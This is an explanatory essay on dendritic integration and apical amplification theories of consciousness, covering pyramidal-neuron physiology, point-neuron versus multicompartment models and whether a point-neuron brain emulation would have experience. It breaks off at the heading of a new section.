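# Apical dendrite theories of consciousness and whether a point-neuron brain emulation would lose experience

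## Pyramidal neurons, point neurons and what an emulation keeps

Apical dendrite theories of consciousness tie conscious experience to a process inside individual large pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet. Each of these neurons has one long branch, the apical dendrite, which climbs to the surface of the cortex and collects signals mostly from other parts of the brain. The theories hold that experience depends on whether those signals can travel down the branch to the cell body and change the cell's output. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki, Matthew Larkum and Talis Bachmann call their version dendritic integration theory (DIT). William Phillips and colleagues defend a closely related theory called apical amplification.

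These theories matter for brain emulation. A brain emulation is a computer model that copies a particular brain cell by cell, from measurements of its structure, and is meant to work as the original does. Most large brain simulations use point neurons, which have a single voltage and sum all their inputs in one place, so they have no dendrites and no distance for a signal to cross. Whether leaving out dendrites matters is partly a question about consciousness and partly about what dendrites do, and physiologists have much firmer answers about what dendrites do.

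### A layer 5 pyramidal neuron

A neuron receives signals on its dendrites, the branching extensions of its cell body, and sends signals along a single fibre, the axon. Signals pass between cells at contacts called synapses. At an excitatory synapse, the sending cell usually releases glutamate, a chemical that opens channels in the receiving cell's membrane and raises the voltage there slightly for several milliseconds. Inhibitory synapses oppose this effect. When enough excitation reaches the place where the axon leaves the cell body, the voltage there crosses a threshold and the cell fires an action potential, a pulse about a millisecond long that travels down the axon toward other cells.

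The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down. A layer 5 pyramidal neuron has its cell body deep in the cortex, with basal dendrites spreading out around it. Its apical dendrite rises from the top of the cell body as a single thick trunk with side branches. In rats, the trunk forks about 600 to 700 µm from the cell body, and it ends in layer 1, just under the surface, in thin branches called the tuft. The whole cell can be more than a millimetre long. Suzuki and Aru (2025), in *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?*, describe these neurons as the major output units of the cortex. Their axons run to nearby and distant cortical areas and, outside the cortex, to the thalamus (a hub in the middle of the brain), the striatum, the brainstem and the spinal cord.

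According to *Burst control*, a rodent layer 5 cell has about 10,000 synapses, and only about a fifth of them come from the surrounding circuit. Larkum's *A cellular mechanism for cortical associations* explains that a synapse's position on the cell depends on where its signal comes from. Feedforward signals, which start at the senses, end mostly in the middle layers, within reach of the basal dendrites. Feedback signals come from other cortical areas and from the parts of the thalamus that the cortex drives, and they tend to end in the outer layers, where they reach the tuft at the opposite end of the cell. Around 90 percent of the synapses in layer 1 belong to these long-range connections. Larkum takes the feedback to carry context, or a prediction of what sensory input the cell should be receiving.

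### Why distant inputs should have little effect

Put like that, the arrangement looks like bad engineering. Passive cable theory, the standard account of how voltage spreads along a dendrite with no amplifying channels, treats the dendrite as a leaky tube. Current that enters at one point flows along the inside and escapes through the membrane as it goes. For a long, uniform tube and a steady signal the result is an exponential decay:

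$$V(x) = V_0\, e^{-x/\lambda}$$

Here $V_0$ is the change in voltage at the source, $V(x)$ is the change that remains at distance $x$, and $\lambda$ is the length constant, the distance over which the signal falls to about 37 percent of its original size. $\lambda$ is longer in thicker dendrites and shorter when the membrane is leakier.

Stuart and Spruston (1998), in *Determinants of Voltage Attenuation in Neocortical Pyramidal Neuron Dendrites*, measured the decay directly. They put one electrode on the cell body of a rat layer 5 neuron and another on its apical dendrite, passed a steady current into the cell body and compared the two voltages. The signal fell by half over about 332 µm. When they added caesium, which blocks some of the channels that are open at rest, that distance rose to 526 µm, so a good part of the loss was leak through those channels. At the rate measured without caesium,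 a steady signal would still have 23 percent of its size after 700 µm.

Synaptic signals weaken much more than steady ones as they travel along a dendrite, partly because they last only milliseconds and the membrane takes time to charge. They also have to drive current from a thin branch into a much larger trunk. Williams and Stuart, in *Dependence of EPSP efficacy on synapse location in neocortical pyramidal neurons*, found that distant inputs shrank more than 40-fold on the way to the cell body.

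Those measurements come from slices of tissue. In a living brain, the loss may be even greater than cable theory predicts, according to *Highly attenuated dendritic propagation of isolated synaptic potentials in vivo* (Cornejo, Bouazza-Arostegui and colleagues, 2026). The team imaged the voltage in dendritic spines, the small knobs on which most excitatory synapses sit, at around 100 µm from the cell body, while an electrode recorded from the cell body itself. When a spine was active and the cell body was at rest, the voltage in the spine rose by an estimated 23 mV on average. In a passive cable, 2.7 mV of this would have reached the cell body, but the electrode recorded only 0.6 mV. Inputs that coincided with others did produce a measurable response. The recordings came from the basal dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons in anesthetized mice, and the effect of anesthesia on dendrites is itself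 debated. The figures therefore don't carry over to the apical tuft of a layer 5 cell in an awake animal, although the tuft is several times farther from the cell body, which would tend to increase the loss.

Suzuki and Aru point out that this is odd, because layer 1 has the highest density of excitatory synapses of any cortical layer, and the brain uses a good deal of energy to change those synapses during learning. If cable theory were a complete explanation, the cortex would be devoting the most resources to the synapses least able to affect the neuron's firing.

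### From a thin branch to a calcium spike

Cable theory alone doesn't fully describe real dendrites, because they contain channels that respond to voltage, and a signal large enough to open these channels can renew itself. In the tuft this begins with the NMDA receptor, a glutamate receptor that passes substantial current only if glutamate has bound to it and the local voltage is already raised. When several neighbouring synapses on a thin twig are active together, they raise the voltage enough for their NMDA receptors to pass substantial current. This current raises the voltage further, producing an all-or-none event called an NMDA spike. Farinella, Gleeson and colleagues (2011), in *Synaptic integration and NMDA spikes in a layer 5 pyramidal neuron model*, put its size at roughly 40 to 50 mV and its duration at 50 to 100 ms. The spike stays in the stretch of twig where the active synapses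 are, because receptors without bound glutamate can't contribute to it.

Larkum, Nevian and colleagues (2009), in *Synaptic Integration in Tuft Dendrites of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons*, showed that the tuft works this way. They recorded from tuft branches so fine that earlier researchers had mostly recorded from the trunk instead, and stimulated nearby synapses. As they increased the stimulus, the response grew gradually and then jumped. The jump lost 86 percent of its size before reaching a neighbouring branch. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors abolished the jump, while drugs that block sodium and calcium channels hardly changed it. In a computer model fitted to the recordings, about nine synapses were enough to trigger an NMDA spike near the tip of a branch, compared with about 43 closer to the trunk.

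An NMDA spike is large where it starts but small by the time it reaches the fork of the apical dendrite, where it measured between 1 and 9 mV in the model. The membrane around the fork is rich in calcium channels. When the voltage there crosses a second threshold, the channels open together and produce a calcium spike, which is much larger and longer-lasting. Larkum and colleagues could trigger a calcium spike with injected current in 39 of 43 recordings near the fork, but in only 4 of 36 on the outer twigs. A single NMDA spike at threshold failed to trigger one in all 20 attempts. Two NMDA spikes on different branches did trigger one, as did one NMDA spike together with an ordinary synaptic input on another branch.

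The signal is strong enough to reach the cell body from the fork. According to Larkum, a calcium spike can last up to 50 ms in slices. It holds the start of the axon above threshold long enough for the cell to fire a burst, typically two to four action potentials at around 200 per second. Input to the tuft therefore has to pass three thresholds, at the twig, the fork and the axon.

The 2009 simulations show how much the first of these contributes. With NMDA receptors working, 117 synapses scattered at random over the tuft, under 3 percent of the total there, triggered a calcium spike. With the receptors switched off and the active synapses confined to the outermost branches, the model needed about 5,550 synapses, more than those branches contain.

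### The coincidence experiment of 1999

A hundred or so synapses acting nearly at once is still a demanding condition. Most of the later theorizing rests on the finding that the tuft's threshold drops when the cell has just fired.

When an action potential starts at the axon, it also travels backwards over the cell body and up the apical dendrite. Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, asked what happens when this back-propagating action potential meets input to the far part of the dendrite. They used slices of somatosensory cortex from rats four to eight weeks old, with up to three electrodes on one layer 5 neuron. They injected a pulse of current shaped like a synaptic input through the electrode farthest from the cell body.

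In the example cell, the far electrode was 770 µm up the dendrite from the cell body. A 0.3 nA pulse there changed the voltage at the cell body by 1.4 mV and triggered no spike. A current pulse at the cell body triggered an action potential that travelled up the dendrite, but it triggered no calcium spike there. When the dendritic pulse started 5 ms after the one at the cell body, the dendrite produced a calcium spike and the cell fired a burst. Triggering a similar calcium spike from the dendrite alone took 1.2 nA, four times as much current.

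The example was favourable compared with the average across all 27 neurons, in which the dendritic current needed after an action potential was 1.1 nA, 49 percent of the current needed without one. The bursts had two or three action potentials, at about 100 per second. Every cell tested showed the effect, including cells that never burst when the experimenters stimulated only the cell body.

The dendritic pulse worked best 3 to 7 ms after the somatic action potential. In one cell, with the current set just at threshold, the pulse worked at 7 ms but failed at 3 and 11 ms. In the eight cells where the threshold was mapped in 5 ms steps, it had a sharp minimum at 5 ms. When dendritic input arrived 10 to 130 ms after the action potential, the threshold was slightly higher than with no action potential. Larkum's later review gives a 30 ms window. That fits these results only if the window also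 includes dendritic input that begins before the cell body fires, so it is safer to think of a preferred interval of a few milliseconds with looser limits on one side.

In all five pairs of connected cells, a single action potential in the inhibitory neuron abolished the calcium spike and the burst but left the first, somatic action potential in place. Stronger inhibition prevented calcium spikes for up to 400 ms. A cell in that state still responds to its basal input but loses the contribution of its distal apical dendrite.

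Suzuki and Aru use the term "dendro-somatic coupling" for the degree to which activity in the dendrite propagates to the cell body. The cell is decoupled when that activity dies out on the way and evokes no action potential.

The mechanism is about as well established as anything in cellular neuroscience, but how often it operates in a working brain is less certain. The clearest results came from injecting current into neurons. When Larkum and colleagues used synaptic input in 1999, by stimulating fibres in layer 1, only 3 of 10 neurons gave a full calcium spike until the experimenters weakened inhibition with drugs. Layer 5 cells also differ between brain areas. *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* (Galloni, Laffere and Rancz, 2020) found that in mice, layer 5 cells in the secondary visual cortex have less excitable dendrites than those in the primary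 visual cortex and are less prone to burst, which is consistent with their shorter apical dendrites. Evidence from humans is limited because it comes from tissue removed during surgery. The review *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types* reports that human layer 5 cells share some electrical properties with those of mice, and that human layer 2 and 3 cells produce NMDA spikes much less readily than rodent ones, probably because their dendrites are thicker.

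### Two equations

The commonest point neuron is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It consists of one equation and one rule:

$$C\,\frac{dV}{dt} = -g_L\,(V - E_L) + I_{syn}(t)$$

$V$ is the voltage across the cell's membrane and $t$ is time. $C$ is the membrane's capacitance, the charge needed to change the voltage by one unit. $g_L$ is the leak conductance, which measures how easily current escapes, and $E_L$ is the resting voltage towards which the leak pulls the cell. $I_{syn}(t)$ is the total current from all the synapses. Whenever $V$ reaches a threshold $V_{th}$, the model records an action potential and resets $V$ to $V_{reset}$.

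A multicompartment model cuts the neuron into pieces and gives each its own voltage. For compartment number $k$ the equation is

$$C_k\,\frac{dV_k}{dt} = -g_{L,k}\,(V_k - E_L) - I_{ion,k} + I_{syn,k}(t) + \sum_{j} g_{jk}\,(V_j - V_k)$$

The capacitance $C_k$, the voltage $V_k$ and the leak conductance $g_{L,k}$ now describe compartment $k$ alone. $I_{syn,k}$ is the current from the synapses onto it, and $I_{ion,k}$ is the current through its voltage-dependent channels, such as the calcium channels near the fork. The sum runs over the neighbouring compartments $j$, where $V_j$ is the voltage of compartment $j$ and $g_{jk}$ is the conductance of the stretch of dendrite joining the two.

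The first equation lacks that sum, which represents the current that flows between parts of the cell in proportion to the differences between their voltages. A model with one voltage has no such differences. Omitting the channel current $I_{ion}$ is less fundamental, because a modeller can add elaborate channels to a point neuron and it is still a point neuron.

Two extreme settings show what is at stake in the sum. If every $g_{jk}$ is very large, all the compartments settle at the same voltage and the model collapses into a point neuron. If the $g_{jk}$ between the fork and the trunk is zero, the tuft can do what it likes and the cell body will never know. A point neuron is thus permanently stuck at one end of a range over which a real cell may move, and it has no way to decouple. The conductances alone don't give the right behaviour either. In the 1999 example they deliver 1.4 mV to the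 cell body, and the burst comes from calcium channels sitting in a particular compartment at a distance from the axon. A point neuron with the same two inputs, each at the strength it has at the cell body, would add 1.4 mV to an input that was going to make it fire anyway. (Reduced neuron models try to recover the burst with very few extra variables.)

Compartments are easy to specify and add. Stuart and Spruston divided the three cells they reconstructed into 610, 1,099 and 1,112 compartments.

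### Emulation grain, and a fly made of point neurons

Anyone who builds a brain emulation has to choose an emulation grain, the level of detail at which it represents the brain. An emulation that gives each neuron a single voltage has a coarser grain than one that gives each neuron ten compartments, which is coarser than one with several hundred. Still finer grains include single channels and the chemistry inside the cell. A finer grain requires more computing and more measurements of the original brain. There is no settled standard for how fine the grain needs to be.

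The most complete attempt so far at a coarse emulation is of the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections from the wiring diagram of an adult fly's central brain, which other groups had traced from electron microscope images. Every neuron was the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. The only free parameter was the strength of a single synapse; the other values came from earlier work. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis fired, but after they shuffled the connection strengths it fired in only 1 of 100 runs. Of 164 predictions that they could check against real flies, 91 percent were correct, or 84 percent excluding one large screen in which most cell types had no effect. In March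 2026 Eon Systems, a company whose team includes Philip Shiu, described connecting this model to a simulated body in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*. It reports that the virtual fly follows taste cues to food, stops to groom off virtual dust, and eats. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 ms. The model brain steers through a handful of descending neurons, whereas a real fly has more than a thousand. These neurons act on controllers trained to imitate walking flies, which the team took from the published body model and modified slightly. The team chose some of the mappings between neurons and movements by hand, and calls the visual input "somewhat 'decorative'" because it has little influence so far on what the fly does. The company lists dendritic nonlinearities, most of the fly's internal state, and learning among the things missing from the model.

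A point-neuron model can get a surprising amount right about which cells drive which behaviour. The errors that Shiu and colleagues discuss mostly involve inhibitory cells, which have no effect in a model where every neuron is silent at rest, and cells that release slow-acting chemical signals. They suggest that modelling each neuron's shape better might improve the predictions, but they trace none of the errors to dendrites.

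This is weak evidence about a human brain. A fly has no cortex and no layer 5 pyramidal neurons, so its emulation omits none of the structures in the apical dendrite theories. A neuron in the model rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV, and each synapse has a weight of 0.275 mV. Solving the model's equations for a single volley of input shows that about 160 excitatory synapses have to act at the same instant to make a resting cell fire, and any 160 have the same effect. In the rat tuft, by contrast, nine synapses close together on one thin branch start a local spike, while the same nine spread over the whole tree have almost no effect. The effect of that spike also depends on whether the cell body fired a few milliseconds earlier. A human brain emulation built the same way as the fly's would keep the wiring but lose these effects of location and timing. It might still produce the right behaviour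 if its builders tuned the synapses well enough to make up for the missing branches.

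## The case that consciousness depends on coupling inside layer 5 pyramidal cells

Even perfect behaviour would not settle whether a point-neuron emulation had any experience. That depends on which brain processes experience requires, and those in pyramidal cells have long been a candidate. Santiago Ramón y Cajal called pyramidal neurons "psychic cells" in 1899. In 1994, as Suzuki and Aru recall, Francis Crick and Christof Koch suggested a "very simplistic" answer, that awareness goes along with activity in the large layer 5 cells that fire in bursts and send their axons out of the cortex. They added that it would be marvellous if this were true. Crick and Koch picked out these cells by their output, whereas the newer theories start from the apical dendrites, where the cells receive feedback.

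### From apical input to a loop through the thalamus

Aru, Suzuki and Larkum published dendritic integration theory, which describes a causal chain, in 2020. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues had already made the theory's central claim in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* (2019), arguing that both being conscious and what one is conscious of depend on the activity of layer 5 pyramidal cells.

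The case begins with the two kinds of input these cells receive, feedforward signals to the basal dendrites and feedback to the tuft. In *An integrative, multiscale view on neural theories of consciousness* (2024), a joint paper by proponents of five rival theories, Storm, Klink and colleagues describe these as categorically different kinds of information. The feedforward signals concern the feature that the cell's patch of cortex deals with, such as an edge at a certain angle, while the feedback concerns what is going on elsewhere in the brain.

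The tuft's signal fades on its way down unless something helps it through, and in DIT metabotropic receptors provide that help. Suzuki and Aru call the receptors in the apical dendrite the "switch of consciousness". The NMDA receptor is itself a channel, whereas a metabotropic receptor starts a series of reactions inside the cell when its chemical binds. These reactions can change how the dendrite handles other signals. Suzuki and Aru name two relevant families, one that responds to glutamate and one that responds to acetylcholine, a chemical that the brain releases in larger amounts during waking and dreaming. They suggest that two of the glutamate-binding types, mGluR1 and mGluR5, may work by releasing calcium from stores inside the cell.

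The higher-order thalamus, which is driven by the cortex and sends feedback to the apical tuft, is the candidate for switching this coupling on and off. In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) describe the evidence as suggestive that the higher-order thalamus controls the metabotropic receptors, which seems about right.

With the switch on, apical input that coincides with basal input can make the cell burst, as in the 1999 experiment. The burst reaches targets including the higher-order thalamus, which then sends activity back over wide areas of cortex. That activity drives more cells and keeps their apical dendrites coupled. DIT's proponents hold that consciousness is, or at least depends on, the rich, brain-wide activity this loop allows. With the switch off, cells can still fire and activity can still spread within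 the cortex, but according to Storm and colleagues, it can't involve the larger loops through the thalamus.

The last link feeds back into an earlier one, because the thalamus depends on bursts from coupled cells to stay active, and those cells depend on the thalamus's return signal to stay coupled. If that signal is strong enough, the loop will tend to settle either fully on or fully off, which would help the theory explain why people lose consciousness fairly abruptly. The loop also makes the theory hard to test. When coupling and thalamic activity disappear together, the timing alone doesn't show which failed first, and silencing one usually disturbs the other.

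### One mechanism for being conscious and for what one is conscious of

Consciousness researchers usually separate the state of consciousness from its contents. Explaining the state means explaining why someone is awake rather than in a coma or a dreamless sleep. Explaining the contents means explaining why an awake person sees, for example, a face rather than a vase. Researchers have tended to study the two with different methods and to treat the state as a background condition for the contents.

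Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021), in *Apical amplification*, argue that this separation between the state of consciousness and its contents is too sharp. Mild sedation changes the state but also blurs what the person sees, and a pain can become so intense that the person passes out, so a content can end the state. An earlier article by Bachmann and the anesthesia researcher Anthony Hudetz, *It is time to combine the two main traditions in the research*, identified layer 5 pyramidal cells as a place where state and contents could interact. Fibres from the "nonspecific" thalamus, which anatomists had long associated with arousal, end in large numbers on the apical dendrites of these cells, while signals about particular stimuli arrive nearer the cell body.

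DIT uses this anatomy to explain why a person sees something or fails to. Suppose someone is looking at a red apple. Cells in the visual cortex that respond to red and to round shapes receive this information through their basal dendrites, while areas that store knowledge about fruit send feedback to the tufts of the same cells. In an awake person the dendrites are coupled, so the cells that get both inputs burst and recruit the thalamus, and the person sees an apple. Under an anesthetic, signals from the eye may still make some of the cells fire, but the feedback dies out in the dendrite and the loop with the thalamus never starts. This is a failure of state. A failure of content can occur when an awake person's attention is elsewhere. The dendrites are coupled, but the cells for the apple may get too little apical input to burst, in which case the brain registers the apple but the person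 doesn't see it.

Timing gives some support to the part of the theory that concerns the contents of consciousness. In backward masking, an experimenter flashes a picture and replaces it with another in the same place tens of milliseconds later, and people often report only the second. Marvan and colleagues explain this by the different speeds of two signals. Signals from the eye reach the cortex about 80 ms after a picture appears, while the contextual signals it triggers take 100 to 250 ms to reach the apical dendrites. If the first picture's contextual signals arrive at 150 ms, they are too late to amplify its own signal from the eye, which arrived at 80 ms, but they coincide with and amplify the signal from a second picture shown at 70 ms. The same timing explains why a cue flashed next to a target, rather than on top of it, makes the target easier to see. The explanation is neat, but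 these effects were already known, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

In 2019 Aru and colleagues made one falsifiable prediction from the theory: any cortical processing that bypasses layer 5 pyramidal cells will be unconscious, however elaborate it is.

How well a single mechanism explains both the state of consciousness and its contents depends on how finely the brain can control coupling. Storm and colleagues hypothesise that directed attention works by maintaining coupling in some columns of cortex, patches a fraction of a millimetre across, and not in others. If coupling can only rise or fall across the whole cortex at once, it explains why someone is conscious at all, but the contents depend on which tufts are receiving input. The claim to unify state and content would then be weaker, though it would keep some force because both would still depend on the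 same cells.

### Amplification, isolation and drive

Phillips and his colleagues came to the same cells from a theory about how brains use context. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm (2018), in *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells*, illustrate it with a mark that can be read as either the letter B or the number 13. People see B when the mark is between an A and a C, and 13 when it is between 12 and 14. The neighbouring characters strengthen one interpretation of the mark, but they aren't needed to see it and can't make it appear on a blank page. Phillips and his colleagues think that apical input affects a pyramidal cell's output in the same way.

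They distinguish three ways in which a cell can treat its apical input, for which Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Cellular psychology*, give definitions:

- In **apical amplification**, apical input strengthens the cell's response to its basal input. Without basal input it produces little or nothing.
- In **apical isolation**, apical input has no effect on the cell's current output, although it may still change the strength of some synapses.
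- In **apical drive**, apical input makes the cell fire by itself.

In the 2018 account, a cell moves between these regimes mainly because its tuft becomes more or less leaky. The tuft is full of HCN channels, which are open at rest and let through a current known as $I_h$. When this current is large, signals from the tuft drain away before they reach the cell body. Noradrenaline, which the brainstem releases during alertness and stress, reduces this current. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm summarised their hypothesis in a table, which is slightly simplified below.

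| Brain state | Noradrenaline | Leak current $I_h$ | What apical input does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asleep | Low | High | Isolated from the cell body |
| Awake | Moderate | Moderate | Amplifies selected signals |
| Attentive | High | Low | Amplifies more strongly and more selectively |
| Extreme arousal | Maximal | Minimal | Drives the cell |
| Anesthetized (ketamine, propofol, isoflurane) | Low | Minimal | Unselective slow waves |

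The first and last rows don't match. Sleep and anesthesia both remove consciousness, yet the leak is high in sleep and minimal under anesthesia. The proposed explanation is that experience requires selective amplification, in which a few cells get a boost and most don't. Isolating the apical dendrites abolishes experience because no cells are amplified, while blocking the leak everywhere may abolish it by letting apical input through in every cell. Phillips and colleagues also mention the possibility that anesthetics open potassium channels which silence the apical input anyway. To support the selective explanation, they cite rats with an inherited form of absence epilepsy, a disorder in which consciousness lapses for a few seconds at a time. Before the seizures begin, the apical dendrites of these rats lose HCN channels and become more tightly coupled to the cell body. If this causes the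 lapses, then coupling can be too high for consciousness as well as too low, which a theory that describes coupling as a switch doesn't obviously explain.

The mental states assigned to drive are less settled than those assigned to the other two regimes. The 2018 table links drive to extreme stress, when people fall back on habitual responses. It classes sleep, including dreaming, as isolation, and the paper acknowledges the odd consequence that dreams might become conscious only when the sleeper wakes and remembers them. By 2021 Marvan and colleagues were assigning dreams, hallucinations and mental imagery to drive. This better explains why dreams resemble perception, because the cells that normally respond to input from the eyes are firing without it. But the same article also states that apical input has little or no effect in REM sleep, when most vivid dreaming occurs, and the two claims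 are hard to reconcile. The regimes are clear enough to measure, but it is much less certain which mental state goes with which regime, and a scheme that can be adjusted each time a state fails to fit is hard to refute.

### Where the two theories differ

The two theories have a lot in common, and Bachmann has worked on both. *Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, a modelling study of a brain signal that appears when people notice a faint sound, lists their shared features as calcium spikes in the tuft, the conversion of single action potentials into bursts, and a layer 5 cell with more than one compartment. Marvan and colleagues call the two accounts complementary, and the differences they list are partly about emphasis. DIT puts the thalamus at the centre, whereas the apical amplification account gives more weight to noradrenaline and the other chemicals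 of arousal.

A more substantial disagreement is over whether the two inputs must match in content. Marvan and colleagues interpret DIT as requiring this, and they think the requirement is too strong. Some apical input comes from the amygdala, which signals emotional significance, not visual details such as the angle of an edge. Cells in higher areas respond to large parts of the visual field. If their content had to match that of cells in lower areas, the lower cells would end up responding to equally large parts, which they don't. On the amplification account, the total apical input only has to be excitatory at the same time as the basal input.

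They also object to the word "integration". An integrate-and-fire neuron adds its inputs, so nobody can tell from the output what each input contributed. In amplification, the cell's output is supposed to carry information about the basal input only. The apical input changes how strongly that information is transmitted but not its content.

This can't be quite right as it stands, as a toy cell shows. Let the cell stay silent without basal input, fire once with basal input alone, and fire a burst when it gets both. Let each input be present half the time, independently of the other. The output then reveals the basal input completely, which is one bit of information. It also reveals the apical input whenever the basal input is present, which is half the time:

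$$I(Y;B) = 1 \text{ bit}, \qquad I(Y;A) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5 \text{ bits}$$

$Y$ is the output, $B$ the basal input, $A$ the apical input, and $I$ the information that one carries about the other. So a receiving cell that can distinguish a burst from a single action potential gets some information about the apical input. It can't determine where that input came from, because the tuft has already added its many sources into one value, as Marvan and colleagues stress. The defensible claim is that the cell's output signals its own feature and that feature's relevance, but not why the feature is relevant.

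These disagreements matter less for an emulation than what the theories share. Both theories require cells that sum two sets of inputs separately and then let one sum change the effect of the other. Phillips and colleagues call these cells two-point neurons, in contrast to point neurons. If the inputs must also match, that would depend on what the wiring delivers to the two points, and an emulation would copy the wiring anyway.

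### Does the dendrite control experience or make it up?

If the theories are right that no one is conscious without coupling inside layer 5 pyramidal cells, there are still two very different reasons why this might be so.

On the gate reading, coupling matters because it controls what activity spreads through the cortex and thalamus, and experience depends on that large-scale activity. On the constituent reading, experience consists partly in what happens inside the dendrite, either the meeting of the two streams or the calcium spike itself. The two readings have the same implications for every ordinary brain, since nobody can remove a person's dendrites and leave the large-scale activity running as before. They have different implications for an emulation, which could in principle reproduce that activity without the dendrites.

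Most of what the theory's proponents have written supports the gate reading. Suzuki and Aru write that decoupling single cells "switches off the complex activity patterns underlying conscious processing", which puts consciousness in the patterns. Storm and colleagues conclude that dendritic integration is "probably an enabling condition" for large-scale integration, and they argue that any theory relying on such integration could adopt the mechanism. A global workspace theorist, for instance, could use coupling to explain how information is broadcast across the brain without changing the rest of the theory. In the abstract of a talk, Aru describes a cellular mechanism that "gates" integration.

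Among proponents of apical amplification, Marvan and colleagues hold that it is necessary for the network dynamics that make up human perceptual experience. They do not assume that "perceptual experience occurs at the cellular level". According to *Cellular psychology*, mental events correspond to macroscopic patterns of activity, which interactions between many small processors help to coordinate.

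The constituent reading also has some support, though it is weaker and less prominent. Aru, Larkum and Shine write in a figure caption that DIT associates consciousness with the subset of layer 5 cells that are firing in bursts. Taken at face value, this locates consciousness in particular cells at particular moments. But "associates" is a weak word, and a mechanism that only gated consciousness would also be active in particular cells. A passage in the main text goes further, leaving the constituent reading open without endorsing it. They note that AI programs may capture what happens between neurons but don't simulate the processes inside them. Leaving those processes out is reasonable if consciousness arises from the interactions between neurons, and "we do not know whether that assumption is correct". They add that by leaving out the other levels, programmers may have left out consciousness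 itself.

In 2007, David LaBerge and Ray Kasevich proposed an apical dendrite theory of consciousness. According to the review *Theoretical Models of Consciousness*, they based it on a special kind of electrical activity that long apical dendrites produce, and they wanted to explain how processing can sustain itself for a long time with no apparent output. This older theory comes closer to committing to a role for the dendrite beyond controlling the cell's output, since the process matters even while it sends nothing out. Marvan and colleagues also point to Sevush, whose single-neuron theory places experience in individual cells. Neither proposal is part of DIT, and the experiments behind DIT give neither one special support because they measure how the dendrite affects the cell body's firing.

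So the constituent reading is mostly a possibility that DIT's proponents have declined to rule out. It matters here because, of the possible readings, it gives the strongest reason to think a coarse emulation would lack experience.

### What the authors say about artificial systems

Nobody in this group has published a view on whether a point-neuron emulation would be conscious. The closest work is a paper by Aru, Larkum and Shine, which is about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In the neurobiological part of their argument, they list features of the mammalian brain that these models lack: pyramidal neurons with two compartments, a central thalamus, a global workspace, and the brainstem systems that control arousal. They infer that consciousness in mammals depends on very specific architectural principles, "more than simple connections between integrate-and-fire neurons".

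Aru, Larkum and Shine's case against consciousness in language models applies only partly to a point-neuron brain emulation. An emulation built from a full wiring diagram would have a thalamus with the right connections, brainstem nuclei, and whatever long-range network a workspace needs. Of the four features missing from language models, it would still lack one, the two-compartment cell. It would probably also lack metabotropic receptors, which they describe as "not usually modeled in artificial neural networks". Their case relies on all these features being absent together, and they don't consider how much of it would remain if only the dendrites were missing.

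They are "not claiming that consciousness cannot be captured within software at all", and they don't argue that the mammalian brain is the only architecture that could support it. Their claim is about how consciousness works in mammals, and it would take further argument to show that every conscious system needs the same thing. They also leave open the more sceptical possibility that consciousness depends on the organisation of living things in ways that no program would capture.

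Phillips, Bachmann and Storm note that researchers had so far observed amplification by back-propagating action potentials only in the mammalian neocortex. If consciousness in general required it, only mammals would be conscious, which they call implausible. They also admit to finding the implications for newborns disconcerting, because HCN channels are absent at birth and develop slowly. They therefore ask whether something other than mammalian cortex could perform the same selective amplification. Marvan and colleagues close with a remark about embodying the capabilities of conscious information processing in silicon. They call the consequences "at present unimaginable", which suggests they think it is possible.

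DIT stands out among neural theories for how much of its explanation lies within single cells. *Mapping Neural Theories of Consciousness onto the Common Model of Cognition* (2025) tried to map five leading theories onto a standard model of the mind's components, such as memory, perception and action, that doesn't include neurons. It could discuss four of them in those terms, but it set DIT aside in a single sentence because DIT is about activity in dendrites.

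### The argument that a point-neuron emulation would lack experience

No one has laid out the argument in full, but everything needed to construct it is available. The strongest version omits the claims that experience is located in the dendrite and that only biological cells can produce it.

1. In a brain like ours, there is experience only while apical input can change what layer 5 pyramidal cells send out. *Experiments on anesthesia and sleep test this.*
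2. The reason is that coupling contributes something that experience needs. It doesn't merely come and go with wakefulness. *Experiments on perception test this, above all those that alter apical dendrites in awake animals.*
3. Any copy of such a brain needs the same contribution in order to have experience, whatever the copy is made of. *No experiment tests this directly. It turns on philosophical arguments about which features of a brain a copy has to share.*
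4. An emulation in which every neuron has one voltage, and sums all its inputs in one place, doesn't supply that contribution. *Work on simplified neuron models tests this, once someone has said what the contribution is.*
5. Therefore a point-neuron emulation has no experience.

The conclusion follows if the four premises are true. However, the word "contribution" can mean two things, and the meaning that makes a premise easy to defend is not the same for all four.

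If the contribution is an event inside the dendrite, premise 4 is close to trivial, because a cell with one voltage has no inside for signals to cross. But premise 2 is then very hard to establish, because altering a dendrite in an awake animal nearly always alters the cell's firing too, and either change could explain a difference in what the animal perceives. If the contribution is control over the spread of activity, ordinary experiments can support premise 2, but premise 4 becomes an open engineering question. Other parts of the model might provide the same control, or a modeller might add it with a variable or two. Someone who supports premise 2 with evidence about control, and then defends premise 4 by pointing out that point neurons have no dendrites, is using "contribution" in two different senses.

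Premise 4 also needs careful wording because, by Suzuki and Aru's definition, a point neuron is always fully coupled. It would be unreasonable to infer that point-neuron networks are always conscious, because the definition presupposes a cell in which two streams stay apart until they interact, and a point neuron lacks that separation. The epileptic rats are a similar biological case if Phillips and colleagues are right about them, although the comparison is loose because those cells still produced calcium spikes, which a simple point neuron does not.

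Evidence unrelated to dendrites challenges premise 1. Suzuki and Aru acknowledge that cats and rats without a cortex behave, with minor exceptions, like intact animals, and that surgeons have removed large parts of the cortex from people with epilepsy without abolishing consciousness. They reply that there are several levels of consciousness, and that at least some kinds probably involve the cortex and its loops with the thalamus. This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the argument can show. If a simpler kind of experience needs no cortex, an emulation that gets layer 5 wrong might still have that kind, provided its point neurons adequately copy the structures beneath the cortex.

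## The case that the function of coupling matters and the compartments do not

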